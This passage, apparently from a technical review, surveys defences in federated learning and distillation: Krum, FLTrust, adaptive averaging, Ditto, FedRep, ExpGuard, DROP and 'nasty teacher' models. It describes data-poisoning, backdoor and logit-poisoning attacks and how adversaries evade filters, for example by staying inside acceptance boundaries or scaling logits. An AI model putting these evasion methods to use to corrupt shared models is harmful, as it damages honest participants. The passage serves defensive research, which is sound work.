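Yu and colleagues found that the users who did better alone tended to write short, simple posts that were very different from other people's. One user, for example, repeats the phrase "gucci gang". A small model trained on that user's posts predicts them well, while a model trained on everyone's posts is less likely to. These users also contributed little to the others. When Yu and colleagues retrained the averaging model without the 7,377 users who had done better alone, its average accuracy fell only from 20.02% to 20.01%.

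### Krum and distance to other updates

The median is one of many ways to limit outliers. Other filters try to identify bad updates and remove them or reduce their weight, and they need some standard by which to judge an update. Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, judges each update by its distance to the others. With n participants, of whom at most f are adversarial, the server does the following in each round:

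1. It calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

If five participants send updates of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, and f = 1, Krum scores each update by adding its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. Each update of 1 scores 0, the update of 5 scores 16 + 16 = 32, and Krum returns 1.

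Restricting the second step to near neighbours prevents a simple form of collusion. Suppose five honest participants send 1 and two adversaries send 11 and 61. If the scores included all the other participants, the update of 11 would score 3,000 and an honest update would score 3,700. The update of 11 would have the lowest score and be selected, because the update of 61 had moved the centre of the group towards it. Krum counts only the three nearest neighbours, which gives the honest updates a score of 0 and the update of 11 a score of 300.

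Krum assumes that the server knows an upper limit, f, on the number of adversaries among n participants, that 2f + 2 is less than n, and that honest updates are independent estimates of the same gradient. The last assumption rules out participants with different data. Even when it holds, the proof requires honest updates to be very close to the true gradient. With 20 adversaries among 100 participants, their typical distance from it must be less than about 1/36 of the gradient's length. Participants can reduce the noise by using more examples for each update, but the condition becomes harder to meet as training progresses and the gradient shrinks.

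Krum uses only one update per round, so it also loses the main benefit of having many participants. Allouah and colleagues derive a guarantee for a slightly adapted version of Krum in terms of κ, the measure of aggregation error from the previous section. Up to a constant factor, κ is 1 + f/(n − 2f), so it is about 1 even with no adversaries.

Distance can also reveal adversaries that only corrupt their data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had some of 50 participants relabel one class of image as another. When 40% of the participants relabelled dogs as cats, the shared model's accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, but it no longer recognised any dogs. They propose compressing the relevant part of each update to a few dimensions, and report that honest and adversarial updates then form clearly separate groups. Their honest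 participants all had similar data, though. An honest participant whose dog images resembled other participants' cat images might well have been grouped with the adversaries.

### FLTrust and agreement with trusted data

A server with some trusted data can judge updates without relying on the majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset, usually of 100 examples. In each round, the server does the following:

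1. It trains the current model on the trusted data to produce an update of its own.
2. It measures how closely the direction of each participant's update matches its own, using the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
3. It sets negative values to 0. The result is the participant's trust score.
4. It rescales every participant's update to the length of its own, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge update.
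5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

For example, if three participants have cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, their weights are two thirds, one third and zero. The server uses its own update to set these weights but does not include it in the average.

Cao and colleagues compared FLTrust with other rules in a federation of 100 participants, 20 of them adversarial. The participants had different mixtures of handwritten digits. The researchers also trained a model on the 100 trusted examples alone, which had an error of 21%. This error is the baseline for calculating the negative transfer gap for a learner that has only those examples. The table shows the highest error across four attacks that aim to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, including one designed against FLTrust.

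| Aggregation rule | Error, no attack | Error, worst attack | Gap, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4% | 28% | +7 |
| Krum | 10% | 91% | +70 |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 23% | +2 |
| Median | 6% | 90% | +69 |
| FLTrust | 5% | 6% | −15 |

Under the worst attack, every rule except FLTrust left this learner worse off than training alone. Krum and the median did much worse than plain averaging. Cao and colleagues point out that nobody had optimised these attacks against averaging, which a single adversary can manipulate at will, so the comparison makes averaging look more robust than it is. The participants had about 600 examples each, so they would probably have done better alone than the server did, and federated training would have helped them less or hurt them more.

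On CIFAR-10, Krum's error was 54% without an attack, compared with 16% for averaging and 18% for FLTrust. FLTrust's error under attack was at most 20%. Cao and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack in which adversaries trained on images with a trigger and then enlarged their updates. The trigger worked on 96% of CIFAR-10 images with the median and on 2% with FLTrust, which cancels the enlargement by rescaling updates.

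FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, but the trusted data must resemble the participants' data. In the digit experiment, the error under attack was at most 13% when 60% of the trusted examples came from a single class. When 80% did, the error was 11% without an attack and 90% under the attack designed against FLTrust. When all of them did, the error was 80% even without an attack.

This requirement could be a problem for a keyboard. Cao and colleagues mention that Google has had employees type on its keyboard to create a clean dataset. A participant whose typing is nothing like those employees' typing could get a trust score near zero, and would then have no more influence on the shared model than under the median.

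### Adaptive Federated Averaging and past behaviour

Krum and FLTrust judge each round separately, so an adversary that they catch in one round can try again in the next. Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, add a record of past behaviour. Their method, Adaptive Federated Averaging, works as follows:

1. The server averages the participants' models, weighting each by its number of examples and by the participant's record.
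2. It measures how similar each model is to the average.
3. It compares the mean of these similarities with their median to see on which side the outliers lie, and discards models that are too far from the median on that side.
4. It recalculates the average without them and repeats the check with a more lenient threshold, until there is nothing left to discard.
5. It updates each participant's record, and permanently blocks anyone who probably sends bad updates more than half of the time.

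The record is an estimate of the chance that a participant's next update will be good. With the researchers' settings, a participant with g good updates and b bad ones has a record of (3 + g)/(6 + g + b). A new participant therefore starts at 0.5, and five bad updates in a row lower its record to 3/11, or about 0.27.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the method with adversaries making up 30% of the participants. The table shows the error when the adversaries gave all their training examples the same label. Multi-Krum is a variant of Krum that uses several low-scoring updates.

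| Aggregation rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Federated Averaging | 2.8% | 3.0% | 35.7% | 37.4% |
| Plain averaging | 2.6% | 8.5% | 35.8% | 80.2% |
| Median | 2.8% | 11.6% | 35.7% | 63.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 4.0% | 79.0% | 77.7% | 77.5% |

The digit experiment had ten participants and the CIFAR-10 experiment had 100. In both, the server blocked every adversary, after about 14 rounds on average for the digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. It was worse at finding participants whose photos were merely noisy, blocking only 2.7% of them on CIFAR-10, although they did the shared model no measurable harm.

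The third column also helps explain the Reddit results. Without an attack, the median did as well as averaging on CIFAR-10, whereas Yu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 11.89 points on the same photos, also with 100 participants. The experiments used different networks and training schedules, but the most obvious difference is that Muñoz-González and colleagues divided the photos at random, so all the participants had similar data. The median lowers accuracy substantially only when honest participants disagree.

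For the same reason, these results are a poor guide to how the method would treat unusual honest participants. The method assumes that most participants are good and that the good ones resemble one another. The server could mistake the "gucci gang" user for a persistent source of bad updates and would then block that user permanently, which no other rule in this section does.

Relying on the record also means assuming that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Under the record's formula, an adversary that had sent 50 good updates could send about 70 detectably bad ones before the server blocked it. The server would still discard those bad updates, so a good record would matter mainly for bad updates too subtle to detect. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that their method may be vulnerable to subtler attacks, including backdoors.

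### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Most of the results above are at least five years old, and newer ones are less encouraging. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) report attacks that substantially reduce the shared model's accuracy despite the main types of filter. Each paper tests filters to demonstrate a new attack, so neither gives a neutral ranking of them. Both measure the shared model's accuracy, so they don't show how many participants would have done better alone.

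Pang and colleagues divide current filters into three groups. The first compares updates with one another or with a trusted update, as Krum and FLTrust do. The second tests how each update affects accuracy on trusted data. The third rejects models whose predictions are too uncertain, on the assumption that real training makes a model confident.

They also identify a reason honest participants' models can differ that the older experiments left out. In many federations, the server doesn't wait for slow phones, so some of the models it receives started from an out-of-date version of the shared model. These models differ from the rest even if everyone has similar data. A filter then has to either tolerate more variation, which makes poisoned models harder to detect, or discard models from people with slow phones.

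Zhao and colleagues describe the general problem geometrically. Every filter draws a boundary around the updates it accepts, and an adversary can stay inside it and still move the model a little in each round. A tighter boundary would leave the adversary less room, but it would also exclude more of the honest participants that the median already ignores.

### Adapting the shared model locally

A participant that gets a poor shared model can try to improve it on its own data, without needing the server or anyone else to change anything. Yu and colleagues tested several ways of doing this:

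- **Fine-tuning** continues to train the shared model on the participant's data. In one version the participant retrains every layer, and in another only the last.
- **Multi-task learning** also trains on the participant's data, but adds a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most for everyone else's. The participant estimates which ones these are from a public dataset.
- **Distillation** uses the shared model as a teacher. The student is a copy of it that trains on the participant's data, and staying close to the teacher's predictions may prevent the copy from fitting a small dataset too closely.

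They adapted the models of all 100 CIFAR-10 participants and 79,097 Reddit users, leaving out users with too little usable text. The table gives the share of participants for whom the shared model was still less accurate than one trained only on their own data.

| Aggregation rule | Reddit, before | Reddit, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.22% | 0.04% | 1% | 0% |
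| Differential privacy | 21.16% | 1.85% | 11% | 0% |
| Median | 52.15% | 18.72% | 34% | 0% |

After adaptation, the median model beat local training for about 80% of the Reddit users. The results seem to use whichever adaptation technique worked best on each user's test posts. If so, they are slightly optimistic, because a real user would have to choose a technique beforehand.

Even so, 14,809 users were better off training alone. Yu and colleagues suggest that the median had kept these users from contributing to the shared model at all, so it was too poor a starting point for them to fix with further training.

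Adaptation also didn't recover all the accuracy lost by using the median. The median had lowered average accuracy by 2.81 points on Reddit and 11.89 on CIFAR-10, and adaptation raised it by 2.12 and 6.34. Adaptation improved the averaging model too, by 2.32 and 2.98 points, so the adapted median model was still less accurate than the adapted averaging model, by about 3 points on Reddit and 8.5 on CIFAR-10.

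### Ditto

Yu and colleagues adapted models that no one had attacked. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, tested whether personalisation also helps when some participants are adversarial. In their method, each participant k keeps a personal model v and trains it to minimise

F(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖²,

where F is the loss on the participant's own data and w is the shared model. The second term penalises the personal model for being far from the shared one. If λ is 0, the participant learns alone, and as λ grows, the personal model approaches the shared model. Unlike the collaboration level in the previous section, this λ has no upper limit.

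A model with one parameter makes the connection clear. If the participant's own data favour the value θ and the loss is ½(v − θ)², the best personal model is

v = (θ + λw)/(1 + λ),

which is a weighted average with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on the shared model. The participant that sent 5 in the earlier example got a shared value of 1 from the median. With λ = 1 its personal value would be 3, and with λ = 0.25 it would be 4.2.

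In each round, a participant trains the shared model on its data and returns the result to the server, as in ordinary federated learning. It also trains its personal model, which never leaves the device, with the penalty pulling it towards the latest shared model. Li and colleagues found that training both together tended to work better than adapting the finished shared model, particularly when an attack had corrupted it. This may be because the personal model doesn't have to start from the corrupted one.

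Ditto was tested against three attacks: wrong labels, random updates, and updates enlarged to dominate the average. Across all datasets and attacks, honest participants' average accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher with Ditto than with the strongest robust method that trained a single model. The single-model methods compared included the median, Krum and Multi-Krum. Ditto also reduced the variance in accuracy across participants by about 10%. The 6-point gain is relative to other federated methods, so it doesn't show how much better participants did than they would have by training alone.

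Ditto reduces a participant's dependence on the shared model but does not limit the damage a bad shared model can do. If an attack moved the shared value in the example from 1 to 50, the personal value would become 27.5 with λ = 1 and 14 with λ = 0.25. A participant that noticed the problem could lower λ further, and a server could combine Ditto with a robust aggregation rule, since Ditto works with any method of training the shared model.

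### Does personalisation remove backdoors?

A participant can notice that a shared model is inaccurate and rely on it less, but a backdoor doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested six personalised methods against four backdoor attacks, using handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. One adversarial participant took part in every tenth round. It could poison its own training data but otherwise had to train honestly.

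The results depended on how much of the model the participants shared. Four methods that share the whole model, including Ditto and fine-tuning, gave no protection. Two methods that share only part of it, FedBN and FedRep, did much better. FedBN does not share the layers that rescale the network's internal signals. FedRep shares the layers that detect features but gives each participant a private final layer, which turns those features into a decision. FedRep reduced the attack's success rate to below 10%.

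The traffic-sign experiment described earlier suggests why. Under FedRep, an adversary may still be able to plant a feature that detects the trigger in the shared layers, but each honest participant learns from its own clean data how to use the shared features. With fine-tuning, the participant also inherits the connections between that feature and the wrong answer. Ditto's penalty pulls the personal model towards the shared one, including its backdoor. Qin and colleagues found that methods were more vulnerable when their personal models depended more on the shared one.

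Qin and colleagues turned this into a repair called Simple-Tuning, which a participant can apply to any finished shared model. It resets the final layer to random values and retrains only that layer on the participant's own data. In their tests, it made models significantly more robust to backdoors and needed little computation. Yu and colleagues had also tried retraining only the last layer, but they didn't reset it first, so retraining would have started from any harmful connections already there. A participant with very few examples might lose some ordinary accuracy with Simple-Tuning, because the reset also discards what the other participants contributed to that layer.

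An adversary that controlled its whole training process, not just its data, might be harder to stop. It might, for example, amplify the feature that detects the trigger, as Gu and colleagues did with their traffic-sign network. Qin and colleagues left attacks by such adversaries for future work. Keeping the final layers private also isn't possible in systems that share those layers and freeze the others, like the ones Arazzi and colleagues attacked.

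Later work uses partial sharing, originally a side effect of personalisation, as a deliberate defence. *FL-PLAS* (2025) proposes that the server aggregate only some layers, and aims to stop backdoors even when a high proportion of participants are malicious. Robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum can't do this because they need most participants to be honest.

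## Federated learning in which participants share predictions

Participants don't have to share any part of a model. In federated distillation, they send only their predictions for a set of public examples, and other models learn from those predictions. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, tested how much harm adversarial participants can do in such a system. Each round of the version they studied, FedDistill, has four steps:

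1. The server sends its current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on its private data.
3. Each participant runs the trained model on every example in an unlabelled public dataset and sends the server the resulting class probabilities. For a photo of a husky, it might send 88% for "dog" and 12% for "wolf".
4. The server averages the probabilities for each example and trains its own model to reproduce the averages.

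Participants in FedDistill share predictions, while those in federated averaging send back the trained model. When everyone is honest, neither method is clearly more accurate. On CIFAR-10, federated averaging classified 88.6% of test images correctly and FedDistill 86.8%. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, FedDistill classified 80.2% correctly and federated averaging 75.1%. Participants also sent less than a tenth as much data with FedDistill.

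### What an adversary can change

In plain federated averaging, one adversary can set the shared model to anything it likes. In the first section's example of robust aggregation, the four honest updates for a parameter add up to 4.2. An adversary that wants the average of all five to be −7 sends 5 × (−7) − 4.2 = −39.2. If it does the same for every parameter, it replaces the shared model with one of its own. To do this exactly, the adversary needs to know what the others sent, and research on adversarial participants usually assumes that it does. A rough guess would also work, because an error in the guessed total shifts the average by only a fifth as much.

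An adversary has much less influence when participants share predictions. The probabilities for an example can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the most extreme prediction an adversary can send is 100% for one class. With 20 participants, a single adversary can move the average probability for any class by at most 5 percentage points.

Even a large group of adversaries often can't change which class comes first. Suppose nine of the 20 participants are adversarial, the honest ones all send 88% "dog" and 12% "wolf" for the husky photo, and the adversaries all send 100% "cat". The averages are then 48% for "dog", 7% for "wolf" and 45% for "cat". In general, if a fraction α of participants are adversarial, they can put a wrong class first only if the right class leads it by less than α/(1 − α) in the honest average. This threshold is 11 percentage points when a tenth of the participants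 are adversarial and 82 points when 45% are. "Dog" leads "cat" by 88 points, so it stays ahead. But it leads "wolf" by only 76, so if the adversaries all sent 100% "wolf" instead, "wolf" would come first, by 52% to 48%.

Predictions also affect the server's model only indirectly. An adversary can change the labels that the server trains on, but it can't choose the resulting parameters. The server fits its parameters to all the public examples, and the honest participants' predictions influence every example's label.

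Roux and colleagues point out that attacks on predictions also work against federated averaging, because an adversary can calculate its update from the same false predictions. The reverse isn't true, because an adversary that can send only probabilities can't send an arbitrary set of parameters.

### A limit on the error in the gradient

For one public example, write Y_H for the average prediction of the honest participants and Y_B for that of the adversaries. The server trains on the label

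Ȳ = (1 − α)Y_H + αY_B,

although it would rather train on Y_H. With the usual loss functions, the gradient depends linearly on the difference between the model's prediction and the label. Changing the label from Y_H to Ȳ therefore changes the gradient in proportion to Ȳ − Y_H, which equals α(Y_B − Y_H). From this, Roux and colleagues derive the bound

‖∇L(w, Y_H) − ∇L(w, Ȳ)‖ ≤ Cα‖Y_H − Y_B‖ ≤ √2 Cα.

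Here w stands for the model's parameters, and C depends on the model and the example but not on the participants' predictions. The √2 is the greatest possible distance between two sets of probabilities, such as 100% "dog" and 100% "cat". The gradient error is at most 0.14C when 10% of the participants are adversarial and 0.64C when 45% are. Plain averaging of parameters has no comparable limit, even with one adversary.

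If the server trains until the gradient for the corrupted labels is zero, it ends up near a solution that it could have reached with honest labels, in the sense that the gradient for the honest labels is at most √2 Cα. Further training on the same corrupted labels doesn't remove the remaining error.

The bound doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy, since a model with a small gradient can still classify many images wrongly. It also covers only one round at a time. Honest participants start each round from the server's model, so their predictions may already reflect damage from earlier rounds.

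### From naive attacks to coordinated ones

Roux and colleagues first compared the two methods on CINIC-10 under naive attacks. The adversaries in federated averaging sent random noise instead of parameters, and the shared model's accuracy collapsed when they made up only 10% of participants. The adversaries in FedDistill all voted for the same randomly chosen class on each public example. With nine adversaries among 20 participants, accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9%.

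This comparison somewhat favours FedDistill, because the two methods were tested against different attacks and neither had a filter. The median would probably have handled the random noise, especially since all the participants had similar data. The test still shows how differently the two methods behave without defences.

The researchers then designed two stronger attacks on FedDistill. In the loss maximisation attack, the adversaries vote for the class the honest participants consider least likely. In the class prior attack, they vote for the class least similar to the one the honest participants favour, such as "car" for a photo of a dog. The adversaries judge similarity by how a pre-trained model's probabilities for different classes rise and fall together.

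Both attacks assume that the adversaries see the honest predictions before sending their own. Roux and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries wouldn't realistically have the pre-trained model either, and use it to estimate the most harm the class prior attack could do.

When nine of 20 participants were adversarial and the server used plain averaging to combine predictions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.7% to 84.6% under random votes, 73.4% under the loss maximisation attack and 68.4% under the class prior attack. Random votes probably do little harm because they are unrelated from one image to the next, so the server's model can't learn a pattern from them. The class prior attack tends to give all images of dogs, for example, the same wrong label, a pattern the model can learn. In source datasets, swapped labels likewise form a pattern that a model can learn, unlike random labels.

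The 87.7% baseline comes from a federation in which everyone is honest, so the 19.3-point loss measures the damage from the attack. Roux and colleagues don't report how accurate participants would have been training alone, so the negative transfer gap is unknown. Under the class prior attack, the server's model was worse than learning alone only if a participant could exceed 68.4% accuracy with its own 2,400 or so labelled images. The server has no labelled images, so almost any federation is better for it than learning alone.

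### Three filters for predictions

Roux and colleagues compared plain averaging with three filters. The simplest is the geometric median, which works the same way on predictions as on updates. For each public example, the server finds the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the participants' predictions and uses it as the label.

Suppose two participants send the predictions (70%, 20%, 10%) and (80%, 10%, 10%) for three classes, and an adversary sends (0%, 0%, 100%). The mean is (50%, 10%, 40%), while the geometric median is about (70%, 18%, 12%). Taking the ordinary median of each class separately gives (70%, 10%, 10%), which adds up to only 90%.

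Adversaries keep some influence over the geometric median because honest participants never send identical predictions. If more than half of the participants sent the same predictions, the median would equal those predictions whatever the others sent.

Cronus, which Chang and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to remove the adversaries' predictions. For each public example, the server does the following:

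1. It calculates the average prediction.
2. It finds the direction in which the predictions vary most.
3. It measures how far each prediction is from the average along that direction.
4. It filters out predictions that are too far away and averages the rest.

The second step is based on the idea that adversaries must vote alike to have much effect, which stretches the predictions along the line between them and the honest group. But a large group of adversaries also moves the average. If the two groups are a distance D apart and 45% of participants are adversarial, the adversaries are 0.55D from the average and a typical honest participant is 0.45D from it. Ordinary disagreement among honest participants could easily hide such a small difference on a single example.

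Roux and colleagues' own filter, ExpGuard, uses the same distances but combines them across examples and rounds:

1. The server measures each participant's distance from the average on every public example, as in the first three steps of Cronus.
2. It adds up each participant's distances to get an outlier score.
3. It multiplies the participant's weight by e^(−score) and carries the new weight over to the next round.
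4. It averages everyone's predictions using these weights.

A difference too small to notice on one image becomes clear over thousands. The third step then compounds this difference over successive rounds. If an adversary's score exceeds an honest participant's by 1 in every round, its relative weight falls to 37% after one round and to less than 0.01% after ten.

The table gives the server's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with nine of 20 participants adversarial in every row except the first.

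| Attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| Random votes | 84.6% | 85.4% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| Loss maximisation | 73.4% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| Class prior | 68.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 85.5% |

The class prior attack lowered accuracy by 8.6 points with the geometric median, 11.9 with Cronus and 0.7 with ExpGuard, each compared with its own accuracy without an attack. The order was the same on CINIC-10, where the attack lowered accuracy by 34.3 points with the mean, 9.9 with the geometric median, 14.5 with Cronus and 1.3 with ExpGuard.

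ExpGuard lost much of its advantage when the adversaries made their votes resemble honest predictions. Under the disguised class prior attack on CIFAR-10, the plain mean did slightly better, with 85.0% against ExpGuard's 83.2%. But an operator doesn't know which attack to expect, and ExpGuard had the best worst-case result, at 83.2%, compared with 78.0% for the geometric median, 77.3% for Cronus and 68.4% for the mean.

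ExpGuard's way of updating weights can also be used with other aggregation rules, but some of Roux and colleagues' results contradict their claim that it significantly improves all of them. Under the class prior attack on CIFAR-10, adding it to the geometric median lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 10.7%, and adding it to Cronus lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 2.3%. Random guessing would be about 10% accurate, so a model with 2.3% accuracy must have learned the adversaries' labels. This suggests that the adversaries had most of the weight. Because weights carry over between rounds, a rule that mistakes adversaries for honest participants early on can give them more influence in every later round.

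### Logit poisoning

The limit on an adversary's influence holds only if participants send probabilities. In many systems they send logits, the raw scores that a model produces before converting them to probabilities. Logits can be any size, so an adversary that sends them has some of the freedom it would have if it sent parameters.

Suppose nine honest participants send logits of 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", and one adversary sends 0 for "dog" and 100 for "cat". The average logits are 3.6 for "dog" and 10 for "cat", which give "cat" a probability of 99.8%. If the server converts each participant's logits to probabilities before averaging, "dog" gets 88% and "cat" gets 12%. The conversion limits the adversary's influence, much as FLTrust does by rescaling every update to the same length.

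Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, designed an attack that exploits this freedom. The adversary rearranges its logits so that the class it considers least likely gets the highest score, then multiplies all the logits by a number greater than 1.

The rearrangement also aims to destroy the information in the logits about which classes are similar. Reversing the sign of every logit would preserve that information. If a model gives four classes scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8, reversing the signs gives a wrong class the highest score, but the first two classes still have similar scores, and so do the last two, so a student could still learn which classes resemble each other.

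The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits in three systems, FedMD, DS-FL and FedDF, dividing the private images equally among participants. With 30% of participants adversarial, the attack reduced accuracy substantially, and by more than label flipping or adding a large vector of similar size did. DS-FL resisted the attack when 10% or 20% of participants were adversarial, which the researchers attribute to a step that makes the averaged predictions more confident. FedDF suffered the least damage. They attribute this partly to its use of probabilities when the server trains the shared model.

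Their countermeasure estimates what honest logits look like for each class and gives less weight to participants whose logits differ:

1. For each participant, the server averages the logits for all public examples of the same class.
2. For each class, it sorts these averages into clusters and assumes that the largest cluster is honest.
3. It measures the cosine between each participant's average and the centre of that cluster.
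4. It converts the cosines to weights, so that a higher cosine gives a higher weight, and averages each participant's weights over all the classes.
5. It combines the participants' logits using these weights.

With 30% of participants adversarial, this brought accuracy in all three systems close to its level without an attack. The baseline was again a federation with only honest participants, so the negative transfer gap is unknown here too.

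The countermeasure depends on a temperature that controls how sharply the weights fall as the cosine decreases. At a temperature of 1, an honest participant can get at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of an adversary. The weighting ignores the size of the logits, so an adversary that multiplied its logits by more than 7.4 could cancel this penalty. At a temperature of 0.2, the weights can differ by a factor of about 22,000, but honest participants whose predictions are slightly unusual also lose more weight.

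*Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that promotes a more plausible wrong answer. The adversaries give a high score to the class they consider second most likely, and the same low score to all the others, including the right one. A photo of a cat might get the label "deer". The second most likely class is usually the easiest to move into first place, as when a wolf looks like a husky. The paper reports that this attack reduces accuracy more than the team's earlier one did on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and a set of street-view house numbers.

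In this system, each participant trains its own model to minimise its loss on its private data plus β times its disagreement with the averaged predictions. β thus acts as the collaboration level, and at β = 0 a participant learns alone. A participant that suspected an attack could lower β without any change to the server. It could also measure the negative transfer gap directly by comparing its accuracy at its usual β with its accuracy at β = 0.

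Tang and colleagues also measure the victims' accuracy separately from the average over all participants. In their earlier attack, the adversaries trained on their own false answers and damaged their own models, so an average that included those models would mix that damage with the harm to honest participants.

### Using distillation to clean a shared model

Distillation can also serve as a defence when participants share parameters. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, use it against backdoors, which Roux and colleagues' accuracy figures would not reveal. The server combines three measures:

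1. It groups the participants' models by their distance from one another and separates out anomalous ones.
2. It keeps a record of which participants it has flagged in earlier rounds and reduces their influence.
3. It creates synthetic examples and trains the shared model to match the predictions on which the apparently honest participants agree.

The first two measures resemble the filters on parameter updates in the previous section and work best when an adversary's model clearly differs from the rest. The third is for poison that gets past them. A backdoor that only a few models contain should have little effect on the consensus, so training on the consensus may dilute the backdoor.

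Syros and colleagues focused on adversaries that poison little data. One fifth of the participants were adversarial, and there were 1.25% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The backdoor made the model misclassify images of one class when they carried the trigger.

The attack's success depended heavily on how participants trained. The attack generally worked better when they used a low learning rate and made few passes over their data, because honest and poisoned updates then differed less. The researchers picked ten training configurations in which the undefended model classified 83% to 89% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and the backdoor worked at least 85% of the time. None of the seven existing defences they tested, including the median, Multi-Krum and FLTrust, protected the model in all ten. With DROP, the backdoor's average success rate was 1.93%.

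DROP dilutes what adversaries contribute, while *FedNed* (2024) uses unreliable participants' predictions as examples of what not to learn. If an unreliable participant calls a husky a cat, the server can train its model to consider "cat" less likely for that photo. This makes use of predictions that another filter would throw away. But if the server mistook an honest participant with unusual data for an unreliable one, it would train the shared model to avoid that participant's correct answers, which is worse than ignoring them.

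### Participants with different data

Roux and colleagues gave all the participants similar data, because differences between participants cause serious problems even without an attack. Their bound on the gradient error also holds when the data differ, but it only limits how far adversaries can move the server away from the honest average. When participants differ, that average may itself be a poor teacher.

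Adversaries may also need fewer votes. If many honest participants have never seen a truck, the average of the honest participants' predictions might put "truck" only 30 percentage points ahead of "car" for a photo of a truck. By the earlier formula, adversaries could then put "car" first if they made up just over 23% of participants.

Like the filters on updates, ExpGuard could treat an honest participant with unusual data as an adversary. For example, a participant whose training data contained no trucks could get a high outlier score in every round, and its weight could shrink almost to zero.

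Sturluson and colleagues proposed *FedRAD* in 2021 for federations whose participants hold dissimilar data. According to Roux and colleagues, participants share their parameters, and the server weights each participant by how well its predictions on a public dataset agree with the majority's. Sturluson and colleagues tested the method only against simple label flipping, which is much weaker than the attacks Roux and colleagues designed.

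Distillation can also increase the accuracy that such federations lose to model poisoning. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024), in *HYDRA-FL*, found this effect with distillation techniques that improve the shared model when participants' data differ greatly. One possible reason is that a participant that uses a poisoned shared model as its teacher learns the teacher's errors along with its useful knowledge.

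Distillation can leave participants better off under attack even when it increases the damage the attack does. Suppose it raises an honest federation's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but also raises the accuracy lost to an attack from 10 points to 15. Under attack, accuracy is then 55% with distillation and 50% without it. If participants would reach 53% alone, distillation turns a negative transfer gap of 3 points into a gain of 2.

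Syros and colleagues also tested DROP and existing defences against backdoors when participants had dissimilar data. Most had difficulty providing complete protection on complex datasets, and the researchers still describe stealthy attacks in such federations as a challenge.

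## Teacher models altered to make their students worse

In federated distillation, adversarial participants do harm by sending wrong predictions. A teacher model can also make its students worse while still answering correctly. Some owners who sell access to their models want this, because they can't easily stop customers from recording the outputs, and a rival can train a copy on them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter a model so that it still works for its users but makes a poor teacher.

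### Training a teacher to mislead

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call such a model a "nasty teacher". To make one, the owner first trains a normal network and leaves it unchanged from then on. The owner then trains a second network, usually of the same design, to minimise

CE(altered teacher, correct labels) − ωτ² KL(altered teacher, normal network).

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. This term keeps the altered teacher accurate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It has a minus sign, so training pushes the altered teacher's probabilities away from the normal network's. The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and ω sets the balance between the two terms. A larger ω harms students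 more but also lowers the teacher's accuracy. The owner doesn't need to know what kind of network the student will be.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on two harder sets of photos, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet with 200. The table gives their results with ResNet-18, a standard image network, as the teacher. The alteration lowered the teacher's accuracy from 95.13% to 94.56% on CIFAR-10, from 77.44% to 77.42% on CIFAR-100 and from 58.73% to 57.77% on Tiny-ImageNet. The students had the same labelled training images as the teacher. The last two columns are calculated from the three accuracies and are in percentage points.

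| Dataset and student | Alone | Normal teacher | Altered teacher | Negative transfer gap | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network | 86.64% | 87.75% | 82.46% | +4.18 | 5.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetC-20 | 92.28% | 92.49% | 88.01% | +4.27 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetC-32 | 93.04% | 93.31% | 89.69% | +3.35 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 95.39% | 93.41% | +1.72 | 1.98 |
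| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% | +6.68 | 9.75 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% | +65.67 | 69.66 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% | +2.63 | 4.22 |
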